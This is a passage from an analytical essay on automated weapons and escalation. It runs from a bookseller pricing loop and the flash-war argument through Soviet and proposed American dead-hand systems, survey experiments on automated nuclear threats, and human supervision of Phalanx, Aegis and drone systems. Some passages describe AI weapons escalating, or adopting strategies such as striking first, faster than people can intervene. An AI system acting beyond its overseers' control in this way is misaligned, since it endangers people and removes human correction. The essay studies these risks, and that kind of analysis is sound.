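Multiplying the two factors gives 1.2684, so the price rose by 26.8 percent a round and doubled about every three days. Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight more rounds at that rate bring it to about $23,698,700, very close to the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, rounds the multipliers to 99.83 and 127 percent. The rounded figures give the same growth rate to one decimal place, but over eight rounds they miss the peak by nearly $90,000.

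Profnath's factor was below 1, so anyone who examined that rule alone would have concluded that it pushed prices down. The problem appears only when the two sellers' factors are multiplied together. A state cannot do the same calculation for its weapons unless it knows how its opponent's weapons will respond.

These programs were also slow, but slowing machines down creates a pause point only if somebody is watching. If the climb began at around $135, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, and either seller could have ended it on any day by looking at the listing. There were many replies because T was long.

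On April 19 profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much. By April 23, according to Anderson, the price was back up to $237.19. One seller could end the climb alone because the other only responded to its price. Similarly, if two weapon systems only responded to each other, either side could end the exchange by stopping, since the other would have nothing left to respond to. But the side that stops has to absorb the last strike, which in a growing exchange is the largest so far. It also has to be confident that the other side's strikes are automated responses and not a planned offensive.

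### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, popularized the idea of a "flash war", in which automated forces would escalate against each other faster than people could control, much as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that political leaders would be unable to decide as fast as their forces act, so wars could spread further than anyone intended and would be harder to end.

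In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that machines now control only a narrow area of war, mainly defense against incoming missiles and rockets. He expects that area to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a front and commanders resemble coaches on the sidelines. He is also not sure that software can follow an order to defend itself without starting a war, as a soldier can.

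Leys worries more about surprise than speed. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against itself, it developed strategies that experts found alien. A weapon that learns similarly might adopt a strategy of striking first that its own commanders had not foreseen. Leys doubts that engineers can remove this risk, because a more adaptable weapon can easily beat a perfectly predictable one. Experience may not help much either, since both sides keep replacing their systems. Neither army will share its software with the other for a trial, and the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says that nobody could test or truly foresee how two adversaries' systems would interact.

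Speed and surprise are separate dangers, and a state that reduces one may increase the other. The booksellers' rules were completely predictable, yet they still drove prices out of control. Eisen could predict strangers' prices to five significant digits and began thinking about how to exploit that. An outsider who knew two states' triggers that well could deliberately set one off and start their automated responses answering each other.

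Politics can also raise the reply ratio. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes states that tighten their "red lines" during negotiations to look tough and write them directly into the software of their drone fleets. Crossing one line sets off a counterattack that crosses one of the other side's more serious red lines. Leaders who want to reverse the process look weak at home. The scenario ends with almost everyone dead, which requires fleets of tens of millions of drones that keep fighting after the people who launched them have died. Its beginning is much easier to believe, because governments do use military threats to bargain, and two that do so at the same time will both raise their ratios.

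This kind of escalation does not require fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers writing in the military journal PRISM, imagined a flash war in 2024 that led American and Chinese leaders to authorize a limited nuclear exchange, even though neither side had deployed a fully autonomous weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly suggests that escalation could come from a combination of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

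All of this is analogy and fiction, as critics have pointed out. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about flash wars have been tested only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. CSIS ran crisis games in 2023 with 29 experienced players and found that information about a rival's AI made no significant difference to their strategy. But the rival's moves were scripted in advance, so the games had no automated loop that could have escalated out of control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also finds no evidence that could settle whether AI makes nuclear escalation more likely. For now, the idea of a flash war has to be judged on whether its mechanism would work with real weapons.

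### Weapons take time to arrive

Software may decide in two seconds, but missiles and ships take time to reach their targets. If each side waits for the other's attack to land before it responds, t has to include that travel time. The following figures are rough illustrations that allow two seconds for the software and 300 seconds for a person to step in.

| Action | Time to arrive | Replies before a person can intervene |
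|---|---|---|
| Network attack or jamming | almost none | 150 |
| Drones 500 meters apart, closing at 50 meters a second | 10 seconds | 25 |
| Cruise missile flying 100 kilometers at 900 kilometers an hour | 400 seconds | 0 |
| Nuclear missile from the other side of the world | 30 minutes | 0 |

On these figures, an exchange between distant states has a pause point before every reply, however fast the computers are. Armies move even more slowly. This objection rules out the most dramatic version of the argument, in which two countries go from peace to general war as fast as a market can crash.

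Flight time does not slow the exchange when detecting a launch triggers a response, because the response comes before anything lands. Two missile batteries 100 kilometers apart, each set to fire when it detects the other firing, could both fire all their missiles within seconds, while the first missile was still more than six minutes from its target. People could use those minutes to find out what had happened, but they could do little about it if the missiles could not be recalled. Launch on warning allows the same thing on a larger scale. In 1914, governments similarly answered one another's mobilizations within a day or two, long before the main armies met.

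How much protection slow weapons give therefore depends on whether a force can wait for impact and still respond. Nuclear submarines can, but a missile battery's crew must fire before impact if they expect the first salvo to destroy the battery.

Others argue that automated clashes would stay small. In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone escorting a crewed fighter rams a Chinese drone that has come too close. Each side accuses the other of recklessness and sends more patrols, but no pilot has died and neither public demands revenge. Leys compares two real incidents from 2016. Americans were outraged when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January, but hardly reacted when China seized one of the Navy's underwater drones in December. Automation might also help leaders avoid escalation, because a government can blame a malfunction and its opponent can choose to believe it. Leys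 concludes that such weapons may make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous.

That is plausible when the machines destroy only each other. It is weaker when they operate close to people, as in Leys's example, where the fighter's pilot was only meters from the collision.

The third objection is that governments have strong reasons to keep their replies small. Horowitz argues that many predictions of AI-driven escalation ignore how much leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that militaries want weapons that work and that they control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that militaries adopt AI to save time, money and staff, and have little need for those savings in planning for nuclear war. These reasons for restraint are strongest for nuclear weapons and much weaker for a jammer or a network defense, where a slow reply may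 be useless and the harm from a mistake looks small.

A limit on the size of each reply also doesn't limit the number of replies. If each reply is 1.1 times the size of the blow before it, up to a limit of ten times the first blow, the two sides reach that limit in about 50 seconds. They then keep exchanging blows of that size, and after five minutes the total damage is more than a thousand times that of the original act.

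### What a growth rate leaves out

No arsenal could supply the 1.6 million in the first table, so that figure is not a forecast. Suppose each side has 1,000 attack drones and the first attack uses one. At a ratio of 1.1, both fleets are gone in just under two minutes. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the rate of resupply to limit even a military run by superhuman AI, because firepower between advanced armies is so great that no system survives for long. Running out of weapons therefore limits a flash war, but in this example the fighting ends only after both sides have lost their fleets, which happens three minutes before a person could have intervened.

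The model also assumes that each side's only aim is to answer the last attack. A government that wants a war can start one without a feedback loop, and one that badly wants to avoid war may not retaliate at all. Kennedy did not retaliate on October 27, 1962, which is a reply ratio of zero in the model.

Automated exchanges also lose some of the signals that governments send each other. In a human crisis, a deliberately weak response can mean that a government considers the matter closed, but a system that measures only damage would register it only as less damage. The players in the CSIS games relied heavily on messages between leaders, and some worried that a highly automated rival would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS responds that software trained on past crises would have learned that governments often send more surveillance and rarely go to war, so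 it would not readily conclude that war was coming. This is a good point about systems that estimate probabilities, but it does not apply to a fixed trigger, which fires whenever its condition is met, however rarely that condition has led to war.

Finally, people learn, as Profnath's owner did on eventually noticing the price. Weisiger observes that in Ukraine every successful weapon has quickly led to countermeasures, from jammers to simple netting, and over months these change how much harm each attack does. Such learning is too slow to help in a five-minute exchange, unless the systems themselves adapt as they fight. They might then de-escalate or do something more harmful, and Leys argues that nobody could know which in advance.

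### Fast exchanges inside slow conflicts

The flash war argument is strongest where weapons act faster than people can decide how to respond. Cyberattacks and electronic jamming take effect almost at once. The same problem arises with drones and missile defenses at close range, where a commander who waits for a full picture may lose what he is defending. Damage from cyber operations and electronic warfare is also hard to measure, so a 10 percent bias in estimating it would be unsurprising.

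These exchanges may do limited harm in themselves. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use the cyber capabilities it had. Weisiger also notes that even a very capable AI has no reliable way into a computer that is cut off from outside networks. The greater danger is the effect of a fast exchange on the slower conflict around it.

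An exchange between automated responders could affect nuclear forces through shared equipment. Some command networks carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, and Horowitz warns that this could put nuclear systems at risk in a purely conventional war. If two automated cyber defenses attacked each other's networks for five minutes and damaged part of a missile warning system, the state that lost it could reasonably suspect preparations for a first strike. Its leaders might have hours to consider what had happened, but they would have to do so without one of their sensors.

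Speed can also change what states do beforehand. Horowitz describes how leaders who fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons may adopt launch on warning or predelegation. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional defeat and very little time.

Alliances are a third route to escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) divides the path from a small war to a great-power war into three stages: great powers join on opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm the situation fail. The risk is the product of the probabilities at each stage. The paper's most pressing example is Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could bring in the United States under its defense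 treaty with the Philippines.

The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, and none of them led to direct war between the superpowers. Rather than concluding that the danger was low, Kempkey and colleagues credit communication channels built up over decades, mutual recognition of nuclear red lines, loose links between patrons and the forces they backed, and decisions that took hours instead of seconds. An automated exchange would mainly threaten the last two. The risk of a great-power war depends on the probabilities of several stages multiplied together, so slightly weakening these safeguards could raise it a great deal. If attempts to calm a crisis failed 3 times in 100 instead of once, the risk would triple with nothing else changed. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to raise this risk, but they concede that the increase may be small and that AI could also improve crisis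 management.

A fast exchange can also destroy the communications needed to stop later attacks. In the last part of Leys's scenario, the United States and China knock out much of each other's communications in the Pacific in the opening days of their war. Before that happens, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire, but the submersibles cannot receive the news, and one of them sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit they cannot call the others off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

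## Why would a state choose to remove a pause?

Governments know about many of these dangers and still approve automatic responses, often for sensible reasons. Some defenses fail if they wait for a person. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, has only seconds to fire. An enemy might also escape retaliation by killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces, so leaders arrange for someone or something to act without them. Finally, a threat is easier to believe when nobody can call it off.

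A state that automates for speed or survival would usually keep the pause if it could, and better radar or a deeper bunker might make that possible. But if a state automates to make its threats credible, it wants to remove the pause and have its enemy know, so giving it more time to decide would defeat its purpose.

### Winning by giving up control

The case for credibility comes largely from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied conflict as a form of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) grouped the threat of massive retaliation with taking the right of way from a taxi, as situations in which each party acts on what it expects the other to do. He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side then has the last chance to avoid a disaster.

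Nuclear threats often need this kind of help because carrying one out against a country that can strike back would be ruinous, which gives that country good reason to suspect a bluff. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. In this table, with made-up numbers, A's result comes first and B's second.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
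|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives on** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. B can now get only −1 or −10, so B swerves, and A wins because A can no longer turn. But if B throws out their own wheel at the same moment, both get −10 and neither can prevent it. Each driver therefore has a reason to throw out the wheel early, before learning what the other will do.

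Removing the wheel also fails if B does not see it. When neither driver can commit, the game has an equilibrium in which each drives on one time in ten, and they collide one time in a hundred. If A secretly removes the wheel, B still drives on one time in ten, so collisions become ten times as common. A's average result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, the same as before. In 1914, General Yanushkevich planned to smash his telephone after Russia mobilized, a secret commitment that would have bound the Tsar without giving Berlin a reason to yield.

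A does not have to make a collision certain, because B does better to swerve whenever the chance that A will drive on is more than one in ten. If the loss from a collision were 100 instead of 10, that threshold would be one in a hundred. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this kind of move "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two climbers roped together in *Out of the Loop*. Neither climber can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can step closer to the edge, where an accident becomes more likely.

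Putting nuclear forces on high alert brings a state closer to nuclear war, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer could remove that last decision, and it would not hold back because of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to. Automation might also shorten a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks discusses Schelling's "little black box", a device that would respond automatically to an enemy's actions. The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by prolonging a standoff to test whether the threat is real.

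A state may remove a pause to convince an enemy that it can't back down, but this is hard to prove with software. Software looks the same from outside whether or not it has an off switch, and a government can quietly switch off a system it has switched on. An enemy who suspects this may not back down. Future AI might change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the possibility that AI as capable as people could let countries make binding commitments, which would help them cooperate as well as threaten each other.

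### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, for survival. It is the best-known automated system for nuclear retaliation. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes how it worked, drawing mainly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build it.

Perimeter was normally almost dormant, and a high official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the sensors indicated one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff's war room. If the link worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter shut down, since leaders who could order a launch were presumably alive. If the link was dead, it gave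 launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

If the people in the bunker launched, the first missiles to leave would carry radio transmitters. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that these rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending firing signals directly to the missiles below, without help from local crews. In a test on November 13, 1984, one missile relayed the launch order to a second in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they seemed routine and it did not recognize the test.

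Witnesses disagree about how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Yarynich stressed that they "can" launch, meaning that they could also refuse. In Blair's account, a small team carried out mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the rockets, and that nobody would need to push a button. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon.

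Nine months later, the missile specialist Viktor Surikov gave the same interviewer a different account, which Hines and colleagues also print. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed such a trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and it was never built. According to Surikov, Akhromeev's adviser Korobushin had persuaded him to reject it.

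Surikov is probably right about the trigger. He had little reason to invent a story in which the army turned down his work, and Yarynich separately told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. Korobushin may have been describing the steps after the launch order, which did run without people. But all three men spoke from memory about a secret program, and the records of both interviews in the Pentagon collection come from notes, not recordings.

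If so, people still made two decisions. Leaders decided whether to switch Perimeter on, and the officers in the bunker decided whether to launch. The second decision was a weak pause point. The officers could still choose not to launch, but they received that authority only after losing contact with the people who could have told them what was happening. In 1983, Petrov had to doubt only one sensor system, which was new and untrustworthy. A bunker crew would have had signs of nuclear explosions and no contact with Moscow, and Thompson notes that soldiers are trained to follow checklists. He asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, and Yarynich said he did not know.

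The United States worried about the same kind of attack but relied more on people. From 1961 to 1990 it always had an aircraft in the air whose crew could send launch orders to the missile silos if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Presidents also gave commanders launch authority in advance. According to Blair, this authority applied under conditions much like Perimeter's, when contact with national leaders was lost and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

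Russia appears to have kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved.

### How a machine could buy time

Keeping Perimeter secret was a mistake by the logic of the chicken game. George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator had not been told either. Lowther and McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, say the United States did learn of Perimeter and signaled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. They do not say when, and Shultz's answer makes an early date unlikely.

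Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson another reason for Perimeter, which was to restrain Soviet leaders. In late 1983 the United States began placing accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and the first impact. Leaders who expected to be dead or cut off after that would have to choose between firing on an ambiguous signal and perhaps never firing. With Perimeter, they could instead switch it on and wait. The missiles would still be launched if the attack was real, but nothing would happen if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese.

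The argument is good, and it means that automating one decision can create a pause before another. According to Korobushin's figures, Soviet satellites could detect a launch from the United States about 30 minutes before impact, and radar could confirm it about 14 minutes before. Leaders willing to wait for an explosion would gain those 14 minutes. They would also have much better evidence, because a nuclear explosion at home is far easier to confirm than a launch on another continent.

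Surikov's interview supports part of this. He said that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications would work after an American attack. If they feared this, a reliable means of retaliation was a sensible remedy. Had the Americans known about it, it might have calmed them too, because they would have had less to fear from a Soviet leadership that could wait. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two sides' fears can feed each other, as each worries about what the other's worry might lead it to do.

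There is much less evidence that Soviet leaders became more patient. Thompson's witnesses describe no crisis in which leaders switched Perimeter on and waited. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said that the main goal was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, so leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire before impact. The Soviet Union therefore had the means to launch on warning as well as Perimeter. The claim that Perimeter restrained leaders rests on what two former insiders said about its purpose.

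Gaining this time also creates a risk. Once leaders have switched the system on, one nuclear explosion and a broken communications link are enough to pass the decision to the crew in the bunker. An accident with a warhead near Moscow might cause both, and so might a limited strike meant as a warning. If the crew then launched all the remaining weapons, no Soviet leader would have had a chance to accept a ceasefire. Blair wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch but that it clearly rose in a crisis, the only time anyone would switch Perimeter on.

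The certainty of retaliation gives leaders time, and automation is only one way to provide that certainty. Submarines at sea also provide it, without a network of sensors that might misread an explosion. The argument for a dead hand is therefore strongest for a country whose leaders or weapons an enemy could destroy in a single strike. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states whose position is worsening.

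### The proposal for an American dead hand

Some American specialists have proposed an automated system even though the United States has submarines that nobody can currently find. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave the president too little time. They quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles fly low and are hard to detect, and either kind could hit the command network first.

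Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They say this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

Lowther and McGiffin list three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its enemies, so that they would be equally short of time and more willing to negotiate. They call AI "no panacea", acknowledge that no system can learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, and say that their main concern is the shrinking time rather than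 any one solution. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that the argument had been far more nuanced than its title. But in March 2024, after the United States had promised to keep a human in the loop, the two published a sequel in War on the Rocks called "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted "eerie similarities" between the proposal and the Soviet system. But the difference that matters most for keeping a pause is that Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system is supposed to be fast enough to respond to an attack still on its way. That would be launch on warning without the president. It would give leaders no reason to wait, and it would act on the kind of evidence that produced the false alarms of 1979,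 1980 and 1983.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, doubts that there is a new problem to solve. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long route than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives the US president more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not the headquarters of the US nuclear forces in Nebraska. O'Brien agrees that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

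O'Brien's other objection is that an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors once the fighting started. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat the world's best players at Go, but every stone on a Go board is always visible. O'Brien doubted that a computer would cope better than people with unreliable or missing data. AI has become much better at weighing conflicting evidence since 2019, which weakens that part of the objection, but no program can recover a reading from a radar that has been destroyed. War on the Rocks published a related warning in January 2024 that AI often lacks the sense of context Petrov used to recognize a false alarm.

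O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort. These letters are sealed instructions that the British prime minister writes for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. They are also a pre-authorized response, and they meet the same need as Perimeter. But a submarine is safe while it stays hidden, so its commander can take a long time to make sure that the government is gone.

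### Do people believe an automated threat?

Schelling's argument is about how the target of a threat will react, and researchers can at least ask people about that. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) did so through three survey experiments in Britain. They studied aggressive uses of automation, in which a state threatens nuclear war to keep something it has taken.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or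 approaching strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

In the first two studies, each person read only one version. The first study told people that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second study, since a real system might have an override. They kept the milder wording for the members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the other threat.

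| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | lower | lower, but not significantly | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

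In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent when the threat was automated. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported using force in each version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's obligation to Estonia and to a belief among some people that Russia was bluffing. Abandoning an ally is evidently worse than the −1 given for swerving in the chicken table. Automation also hurt Russia less than they had predicted, because it did not make the public significantly more afraid of Russia or more willing to spend money on defense.

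The MPs' answers fit Schelling's conclusion but not his reasoning. In theory, people yield to an automated threat because they think it is more likely to be carried out. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

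Only the first study found effects on both belief and behavior. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. That summary is a little stronger than the evidence from the MPs, the group closest to real decisions.

The scenario also leaves out the hardest part of making a commitment, which is convincing the other side that it is real. Respondents knew the system was on because their own intelligence agencies had told them. In a real crisis, a British government would have to wonder whether the system existed, whether it worked and whether Putin had kept a way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even an uncertain claim could add some credibility, but they did not test such a claim.

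The MPs also faced no consequences for their survey answers, and most would not take part in the government's actual decision. Participants could not negotiate with Moscow, look for a way around the red line, or announce that Britain's missiles were now automated too. The experiment therefore could never end with both sides having given up the ability to back down.

The experiments also cannot show whether any leader would want such a system. It might make an enemy a few percentage points more likely to give way, but it would also expose the leader's own country to errors in its sensors and software. Soviet generals seriously feared an American attack when Akhromeev considered a design for a fully automatic trigger, but by Surikov's account he rejected it.

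## Can human supervisors stop the automated responses now in service?

Marshal Akhromeev rejected an automatic trigger for nuclear missiles, but armed forces have let smaller weapons fire automatically since about 1980. Most of these weapons defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, usually under a person's supervision. Whether that person could prevent a mistaken shot depends on how much time they have, what other information they can check, and whether they have practiced overriding the system.

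### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is the last defense of many warships. Once a sailor sets it to automatic, it searches for objects whose speed and course resemble those of an attacking missile, fires at them, and checks whether it has hit. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last five kilometers in 17 seconds. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, or roughly five seconds' flight.

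Leaving such a gun switched off is also dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In February 1991 the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx on automatic when Iraq launched a missile at the battleship *Missouri*. The gun fired at a cloud of metal strips that the *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the battleship before anyone could have stopped the burst, though nobody died.

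Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles with a much longer range. Its crew writes "doctrine statements" that define which radar tracks count as threats, and chooses how much the system may do automatically. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes settings from manual control to Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires at any track that fits its doctrine unless someone intervenes. When a captain approves a doctrine statement and selects Auto-Special, he or she pre-authorizes every shot that follows.

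Operators of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defense system, have a similar choice. They can approve each engagement or let it fire by itself, as the Army has done against ballistic missiles.

Network defenses act faster than any of these. Commercial and government software blocks suspicious traffic and disconnects infected computers from the network without human approval, and an administrator can usually reverse a mistake in minutes. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could also counter-attack automatically. He worried that someone could route an attack through another country's computers, and that the program would then strike those computers. The agency has never confirmed his account, and no government publicly acknowledges running an automatic counter-attack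 system.

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed designers to automate the end of a drone attack. A pilot picks a target, and software then tracks it and flies the drone the last few hundred meters, even if the radio link fails. A drone that locks on at 500 meters and flies at 25 meters a second cannot be recalled for the last 20 seconds. CSIS reports that target recognition and help with navigation are already routine there, although one small drone can still need three to six people to operate it.

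It is unclear how far Russia has gone beyond this. The same CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Israel's Harpy, an older weapon in service since the 1990s, attacks without a pilot choosing the target. It circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its library.

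The table compares these systems. The times assume typical speeds and are only rough.

| System | Status | What happens if nobody acts | Time to stop a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on automatic | In service | It fires | 5 to 17 seconds |
| Aegis in Auto-Special | In service | It fires | About 80 seconds for a low, subsonic missile; under 30 for one three times as fast |
| Patriot on automatic | In service | It fires | About a minute in one fatal case |
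| Network blocking | In service | It blocks | None beforehand, but people can undo it |
| Drone with a locked target | In service in Ukraine | It completes the attack | None once the link is lost |
| Space-based interceptors | Planned | Not yet settled in public | Probably seconds |

The Aegis warning times are short because the Earth's curvature prevents a ship's radar from detecting a missile skimming the waves until it is about 25 kilometers away. Better software would not lengthen the warning, but an aircraft overhead might.

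### What governments have only announced

The space-based interceptors in the last row are part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in May 2025 and wanted working before the end of his term. They would hit long-range missiles while the engines were still burning, a phase that lasts about three minutes for a solid-fuel missile. If the sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach the missile, there are 15 seconds left to decide whether to fire.

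A defense of this kind would therefore have to rely largely on pre-authorized responses. Its errors would probably do less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, since an interceptor that hit the wrong rocket might destroy a satellite or a research payload. But in a crisis, the rocket's owner might think the interception was deliberate.

The Pentagon also plans a headquarters for uncrewed forces, Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach its first operational capability by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon intends to submit a candidate for commander to the president by January 7. Creating this type of command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate his existing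 authorities, according to the memo.

It is less clear whether AI agents are already in service. The January 2026 strategy that calls for them also directs the Pentagon to accept the risks of imperfect alignment, on the grounds that moving too slowly would be riskier. Within days, according to Davidovic, the Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language. But Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform sold by Anduril, is built around agents based on language models.

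### What American policy asks of a supervisor

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Phalanx fits that definition. Many people still believe that American rules require a human to approve every shot. A defense official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such rule.

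The directive requires three senior officials to approve the development of most new autonomous weapons, and it requires a second approval before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons target objects rather than people. The 2023 text also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This is a reasonable way to protect a drone boat from a missile, but if two rival navies each sent out drone boats under a similar rule, their defenses could start responding to each other without a senior official on either side having reviewed the weapons.

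The drone with a locked target is also exempt from senior review, because the directive classifies it as semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when the military is most likely to field a rushed design.

Outsiders can rarely tell how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it.

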